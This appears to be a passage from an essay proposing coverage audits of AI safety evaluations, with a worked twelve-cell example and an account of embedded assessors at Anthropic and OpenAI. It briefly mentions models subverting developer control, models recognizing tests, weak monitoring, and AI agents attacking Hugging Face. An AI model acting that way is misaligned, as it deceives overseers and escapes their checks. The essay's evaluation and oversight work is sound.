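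In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating as a whole. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

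The right grade for the claim is therefore "inferred on stated grounds", and part of what it covers can't currently be measured. METR agreed with the rating, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason may not last, since it becomes weaker as models improve. METR had already found in June that it couldn't use its tasks to set an upper bound on the capabilities of Mythos 5, one of the models in the report.

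Readers also need to be able to see the grounds for a claim. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and no way of knowing it. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also have blocked the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

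METR had much more access for two assessments of automated research that it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so although outsiders still can't check the inference, they know which parts they have to take on trust.

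A version of Anthropic's misalignment claim that fits these findings might read: "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in our July 2026 models to be low. No test sets an upper bound on this risk. We base the rating largely on limits on what these models can do, and we cannot yet reliably measure misalignment in models that may recognize tests. METR agreed with the rating but did not consider our evidence adequate to rule misalignment out." From this wording, a reader would know to stop relying on the claim once the models become much more capable.

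### Whether admitting ignorance helps

A developer could fairly object that this scheme would produce too many disclaimers. A product with 1,344 cells might need more than a thousand statements that safety has not been established, and people would soon stop reading them. Medicine gives this objection some support, since doctors prescribed many drugs to children even though the labels gave no guidance on pediatric use.

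A developer only has to grade the cells that its claim covers. It can also group cells and list the gaps by how much each could add to the combined bound, largest first. An untested language that makes up 5% of use can add as much as 5 percentage points, while one that makes up 0.01% adds almost nothing. A rare use may still belong near the top of the list if the possible harm is severe.

Such a list can also change what buyers do. A benefits office that learns of a gap in discrimination testing can run its own test, choose another model, or keep a human in charge of decisions.

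A better objection is that disclosure would hurt honest developers. If one company lists 20 gaps in its evaluations and its rival lists none, customers may conclude that the rival's model is safer. This may be why Reuel and colleagues found no developer that reported leaving a topic unevaluated. Drug labels avoid the problem because every manufacturer has to use the same sentence in the same circumstances. AI developers would probably need a similar rule from a regulator, a large customer or an industry agreement.

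### Whether developers can assume what they like

Other critics would find the scheme too permissive, because a developer can make any harm look unlikely by picking a low enough prior, the starting probability that Bayes' rule requires. The table shows the probability that a harm is present after tests find nothing.

| Prior | Tests would catch the harm 10% of the time | Tests would catch it 90% of the time |
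|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 9.1% |

Weak tests barely move the estimate from the prior, so a developer that starts at 1% and announces a risk of 0.9% is mostly reporting its own assumption. Strong tests greatly reduce the probability from any of these starting points, though people with different priors still won't agree exactly.

The scheme limits this freedom by keeping the prior out of its strongest grade, tested and bounded. That grade relies on the rule of three, which uses only test results, so a developer can't reach it by choosing an optimistic prior. For an inferred claim, the developer should publish the prior and the chance that its tests would have caught the harm as separate numbers, and give its reasons for the prior. A reader who considers 1% too low can then redo the calculation with 20%. Cotra argues more broadly that companies'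 claims about loss of control are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views.

A prior can also be based on facts. If a developer found a certain problem in four of its last 20 models, 20% is a reasonable prior for the next one, and 1% would need a good explanation. For a new kind of harm, there may be no such record, and even careful people will disagree about the prior.

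The quality of the tests is easier to establish. A colleague can secretly plant, say, 20 flaws in copies of a model and count how many the testers find. If they find all 20, the detection rate for flaws of that kind is at least 86% at 95% confidence. If they find only two, a clean result from those tests is weak evidence that the model lacks such flaws, whatever prior the developer starts with.

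## How to audit coverage

A coverage audit checks which cells a developer tested, how well it tested them, and whether its safety claims cover only those cells. The procedure below combines methods from AI evaluation and medicine and is not an established standard.

1. List the harms, using several taxonomies, incident reports and the people affected, before looking at which tests exist.
2. Combine the harms with user groups, languages and settings to lay out the cells.
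3. Score the evidence in each cell.
4. Weight each cell by exposure and severity.
5. Match every sentence of the safety claim to the cells it covers.
6. Apply an inclusion rule to decide which cells need tests of their own.
7. Publish each gap with a reason and a dated plan.
8. Have someone independent check the work, with a right to publish.

Researchers and companies have tried most of these steps separately. Steps 3 and 4 have the best worked examples, and outside assessors began doing something close to step 8 in late 2026. Step 7 has hardly any precedent in AI.

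### Harms, cells and evidence

Someone who begins step 1 with the available benchmarks will tend to list the harms those benchmarks measure, and so will find few gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) started instead from the EU code's list of capabilities and tendencies, and so found that six widely reported benchmarks had no questions on evading human oversight. But any single list omits some harms, and this one has no entry for advice about eating disorders.

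Affected people can name harms that no taxonomy includes. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries. In Singapore, people without lawyers get legal information from a chatbot in small claims tribunals, so a wrong answer could make them lose their case. Legal professionals there and in Qatar use language models to translate interviews and documents. A tester in California might think of bad legal advice but not of a mistranslated interview. None of the companies interviewed said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

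Incidents at other companies belong on the list too. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a reporting scheme for AI developers, asks whether an organization uses incident reports to identify risks, including reports that others have shared. A company launching a companion app could learn a lot from the lawsuits against Character.AI.

In step 2, the settings should include training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An audit of only the released product would have no cell for that earlier stage.

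For step 3, auditors can borrow parts of existing methods. They can use an AI model to sort test items into cells if people check a sample, as Prandi and colleagues did. The 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues used for release reports measures only how fully a developer describes a test, so an audit also needs a measure of how much the test proves. The number of tests and the upper bound on the failure rate work well for harms that testers can sample. Auditors have to use the grades of claim for other harms, such as sabotage.

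### Exposure and severity

For step 4, auditors can estimate exposure to each harm with the formula from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, don't show how current products behave. Two of the figures don't match the formula, apparently because the refusal rates for violence and sexual content are swapped between the paper's main text and an appendix.

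| | Violence and extremism | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (share of real prompts) | 0.79% | 5.93% |
| Refusal rate in the main text | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Frequency by the formula | 0.0015 | 0.0090 |
| Frequency printed in the main text | 0.0115 | 0.0012 |
| Refusal rate in the appendix | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Frequency by the formula | 0.0012 | 0.0115 |

The printed frequencies match the appendix's refusal rates but are in the wrong columns. Whichever rates are correct, unrefused prompts about sexual content are six to ten times as common as those about violence. The printed figures reverse this order, so an auditor who copied them would put the wrong category first.

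Refusal rates are also a poor measure of harm. A model can safely answer a question about extremism by explaining the history accurately, and refusing to talk to a suicidal user can leave that person worse off. An audit should therefore replace the refusal rate with the share of responses that testers judge harmful. The prevalence figures have limits too, because they come from WildChat, whose users may not resemble those of any particular product, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

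The same paper has a better example for current models, a small benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. It starts with an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have used generative AI for mental health advice, then multiplies that number by assumptions about how often they do so, which product they use and how common each problem is. For severity, it converts a four-level clinical scale into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

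In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But ChatGPT has far more teenage users, so the researchers estimated 46,200 such conversations a month for OpenAI's model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. After weighting for severity and for how far the answers fell short, they put the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of injured teenagers, but they show how one model can need fixing much more urgently than another with the same score.

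Yu and colleagues also express severity in money. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo fails 0.6% of copyright tests, 1% of a platform's 3.6 million yearly queries are of that kind, 0.2% of failures lead to a lawsuit, and a lawsuit costs about $31,600. Multiplying these gives roughly $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. A finance department would find this estimate useful, but it counts only harms that lead to lawsuits.

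### An audit of twelve cells

Suppose a company plans to offer a chatbot to adults and teenagers in English and Hindi. To keep the example small, the auditor lists only three harms: dangerous advice about medicines, dangerous responses to users at risk of self-harm, and help with making weapons. Three harms, two languages and two age groups make twelve cells.

The auditor estimates exposure from a trial version of the product. A failure is an answer that testers judge dangerous. The company found two failures in its 630 tests on medicines with English-speaking adults and none in its other tests. The upper bounds on the failure rate use 95% confidence, and an untested cell has a bound of 100%. The number of possible failures is the number of conversations multiplied by the upper bound.

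| Cell | Conversations per million | Tests | Upper bound | Possible failures per million | Exposure-first rank | Severity-first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, English, adults | 20,000 | 630 | 1% | 200 | 4 | 12 |
| Medicines, English, teenagers | 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 2,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Medicines, Hindi, adults | 5,000 | 60 | 5% | 250 | 3 | 11 |
| Medicines, Hindi, teenagers | 500 | 0 | 100% | 500 | 2 | 8 |
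| Self-harm, English, adults | 800 | 600 | 0.5% | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Self-harm, English, teenagers | 300 | 300 | 1% | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Self-harm, Hindi, adults | 200 | 60 | 5% | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Self-harm, Hindi, teenagers | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Weapons, English, adults | 60 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 12 | 7 |
| Weapons, English, teenagers | 15 | 0 | 100% | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Weapons, Hindi, adults | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 6 | 1 |
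| Weapons, Hindi, teenagers | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The exposure-first ranking counts every failure equally. The severity-first ranking counts a self-harm failure 100 times as much as a medicines failure, and a weapons failure 10,000 times as much. Under the severity-first ranking, medicines requests from English-speaking teenagers fall from first to fifth, while weapons requests from Hindi-speaking adults rise from sixth to first. The six untested cells account for about 9% of these conversations but 85% of the possible failures.

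In step 5, the auditor takes the company's draft announcement sentence by sentence:

- **"Our assistant is safe for everyone aged 13 and over, in English and Hindi."** This covers all twelve cells, and six have no tests.
- **"It gives safe advice about medicines."** This covers four cells, and the two for teenagers have no tests.
- **"It does not help anyone make weapons."** This covers four cells, and only one has tests.
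- **"In 600 test conversations with English-speaking adults about self-harm, it gave no dangerous answers."** This covers one cell and matches the evidence.

METR's review of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research is a good example of this step. METR objected that the argument overlooked how a model could contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, even without fully automating it. The argument therefore left out a cell that its conclusion covered.

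Step 6 applies NIH's three cases to the cells, with enough prompts for a useful bound taking the place of enough patients.

Teenagers need separate tests on medicines because there is strong evidence that they differ from adults in ways that matter. Doses can depend on age and weight, and some ordinary medicines, such as aspirin, can be dangerous for young people. Instructions for a weapon, however, are equally dangerous whoever reads them. If this chatbot doesn't receive the user's age, and teenagers in the trial worded weapons requests much as adults did, then the English result for adults can also cover English-speaking teenagers, and a single new test can cover Hindi speakers of both ages. For self-harm in Hindi, nobody knows whether teenagers' results differ from adults', so the company has to include teenagers in the test and report their result separately.

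This leaves four untested gaps:

| Gap | Possible failures per million | Exposure-first order | Severity-first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, English, teenagers | 2,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Medicines, Hindi, teenagers | 500 | 2 | 4 |
| Self-harm, Hindi, teenagers | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Weapons, Hindi, all ages | 25 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the company can write only 300 new prompts before release. Under exposure-first weights, it should use them to test questions about medicines from English-speaking teenagers, where 300 tests without a failure would cut the possible failures from 2,000 to 20 per million. Severity-first weights would instead favor testing weapons requests in Hindi.

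The company and its critics may never agree on whether a weapons failure is 10,000 times as bad as wrong advice about a medicine, but they may not need to. The weapons gap overtakes the gap on medicines for English-speaking teenagers once a weapons failure counts more than 80 times as much, because 25 × 80 = 2,000. If the audit publishes this threshold, people only have to decide whether the right number is above or below 80, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact weight.

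The auditor should also vary the assumed 100% failure rate for untested cells. At 10%, medicines for Hindi-speaking adults would come first under exposure-first weights, with 250 possible failures against 200 for English-speaking teenagers. A company that had thought 60 clean tests in Hindi were enough might then run more. Weapons requests in Hindi would still come first under severity-first weights.

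The weights don't affect the wording of the announcement. Step 5 asks only whether adequate evidence covers a cell, so the first three sentences have to change under either ranking, and the company can't choose convenient weights to rescue a broad claim. The new version might read:

"In tests with adults, the assistant gave dangerous advice about medicines in at most 1% of English conversations and 5% of Hindi ones, at 95% confidence. In 3,000 English tests, it never helped make a weapon. We have not established its safety for advice to teenagers about medicines, for Hindi-speaking teenagers at risk of self-harm, or for weapons requests in Hindi."

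The sentence about 600 self-harm conversations can stay as it is.

In step 7, the company publishes an entry for each gap. An entry might read: "We have not tested advice to teenagers about medicines, because no pediatric pharmacist has reviewed our prompts. We will publish results from 300 English prompts by March 31. If we miss that date, the assistant will refer teenagers' questions about medicines to a pharmacist until the results are out." The last sentence matters most because it sets a consequence for missing the deadline. Drug companies finished only about a quarter of required studies in children by the original deadline, and AI companies would probably do no better without a consequence.

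### What current templates record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant reporting template, built by the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the count of release reports. The template combines information about benchmarks, individual test runs and models into one record, and software fills in most of it from existing sources. The record shows whether someone could reproduce a score, how complete its documentation is, who produced it, and whether it is comparable with other scores.

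The template also breaks each score into levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single subset and scoring rule. A reader can trace "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to one part of a 500-question version of that mathematics test. This would help with step 5 when a safety claim contains a number, but not with a claim such as OpenAI's "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which has none.

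By June 2026 the system held more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. An auditor should therefore be cautious about counting a cell as fully covered when it has only one published score.

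According to a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the project treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". This rule is useful for readers, who shouldn't assume good results where none are reported. It is a less reliable guide to developers' motives, since a developer may have left a detail out by accident or never run the test.

Other templates cover related parts of the problem. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a shared collection for test results. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, helps outside assessors document the conditions they worked under. A coverage audit could use all of these for steps 3 and 8, but it would still need a separate document for untested cells. Reuel, Chim and colleagues chose to exclude decisions that are rarely published, such as commitments made before a test, from their system. Decisions about why to leave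 a gap and when to close it fall into this category.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent checking changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, when both companies began to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will test models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also admits that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

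In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR may also disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions, and has already done so.

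Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but its arrangement with Accenture fits this principle awkwardly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the work may still want the contract renewed.

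OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The agreements show in some detail who sets the scope.

| Assessor | Subject | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
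| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Both sides agreed on four questions and limited access for six people over four months |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of selected internal alignment tests | Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

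In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the program falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The right to publish has limits as well. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms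 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says access to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

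These are serious attempts to check some very hard cells, but none is a coverage audit. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards for its first phase, and METR's published reviews at Anthropic have examined automated research and misalignment. An assessor with excellent access to one training run can't tell whether the company has tested advice to teenagers in Hindi. Transluce comes closest to step 8, because it will examine what OpenAI's alignment tests cover as well as what they find.

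An auditor could check coverage across all harms with much less sensitive access than most of this work requires. The auditor mainly needs a dated list of the company's internal tests, the number of prompts in each cell, the results, some transcripts and rough exposure figures. The auditor also needs the right to add to the list of harms, because a company that controls that list can keep an embarrassing gap out of the audit.

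### Objections

A coverage audit could turn into box-ticking if a company runs 60 easy prompts in every cell and declares the table complete. Spot checks guard against this better than longer forms do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues note that checklists have historically been little used and take a lot of effort. If 20 of 100 cells contain poor tests and an auditor examines ten cells at random, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one poor test. The auditor can also write a few new prompts for each chosen cell. If the model fails these much more often than it fails the company's prompts, the company's prompts were probably too easy.

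A fixed list of harms would go out of date. Yu and colleagues recommend revising benchmarks continually and asking affected communities whether the scenarios match harms they experience. The paper cites research that found different groups of prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing", including operational planning and role-play, which could need separate cells. An audit list should therefore have a version number, an expiration date and a row for incidents that fit nowhere else. If that row keeps growing, the list needs revision. Auditors should keep a core set of cells unchanged so that readers can compare results from year to year.

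Cost is a harder problem for small developers. Twelve cells with 300 prompts each come to 3,600 prompts, and some need review by clinicians or speakers of less common languages. A small company can reduce the cost by making narrower claims. A firm that sells an English-language tool for adult accountants doesn't need to test advice to teenagers in Hindi if it says whom the tool is for and keeps others from using it.

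Small developers can also reuse test results from the larger company whose model they build on. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes Batzner, a member of the shared reporting project, who expects better metadata to help small providers especially. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that has retrained the model needs to repeat at least some tests. Regulators could reasonably start with the largest developers, whose products account for most exposure.

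Publishing gaps in coverage might help people misuse a model, but for most gaps this worry is weak. Learning that a developer hasn't tested for discrimination, for example, doesn't help anyone attack a benefits office. Revealing that nobody has tested weapons requests in Hindi does suggest something to try, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for withholding some safety information from the public. But anyone can type a weapons request in Hindi, so keeping that gap secret would protect little.

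Some gaps should be kept secret temporarily, such as a monitoring system's failure to check one type of traffic. The developer could give the details to the independent auditor and the regulator, publish only the broad category, and reveal the rest after a fixed period. It must still narrow its safety claim in the meantime. If attackers could learn too much even from the narrower claim, the developer should close the gap before release.

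### Do the flagged gaps predict incidents?

Audits should also be tested, most directly by checking whether the gaps that auditors flag at release predict later incidents better than chance. The failures on emotional reliance and voting information both involved subjects that companies had tested poorly, but they don't show whether gaps predict incidents. Those cases are known because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the subjects that were tested just as poorly but had no incidents.

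To test the audit fairly, researchers would first publish a dated list of flagged cells. Over the next year, people who hadn't seen the list would assign each reported incident to a cell. The researchers would then compare the share of incidents in flagged cells with those cells' share of use. Use is the right baseline because a cell with ten times as many conversations would produce about ten times as many incidents even if the audit were worthless.

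Suppose the flagged cells account for 10% of use and the product has 30 incidents in a year. About three would fall into flagged cells by chance. If nine do, the audit has probably identified real weak points, since chance would produce nine or more only about 0.2% of the time. Six would be much less convincing, because chance would produce six or more about 7% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 80 incidents to detect a doubling of the flagged share, from 10% to 20%, with 80% power. Few products have that many on public record, so developers would have to pool their results.

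Later incidents are a biased test of an audit's predictions. If a developer fixes the cells the audit flagged, those cells will have fewer incidents, and the audit will look like a bad predictor even though it was useful. Journalists and outside testers will also read the list and look for failures in those cells, which may make a poor audit look accurate.

Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing flagged and unflagged cells at random, soon after release and before any repairs, and running the same number of new prompts in each. If the model fails no more often in the flagged cells, the auditors' judgment adds little. This version doesn't depend on journalists or lawsuits, and a single developer could run it within weeks. It would work well for advice about medicines or voting, but not for catastrophic harms, where no prompt can stand in for the real event and everyone hopes no incidents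 occur.

The audit should also have to predict failures better than a simpler method, which is to flag the cells where the previous model failed most often, without listing harms or talking to anyone. If the simpler method predicts failures as well as the eight steps do, developers should use it for familiar harms and put the effort saved into looking for new ones.
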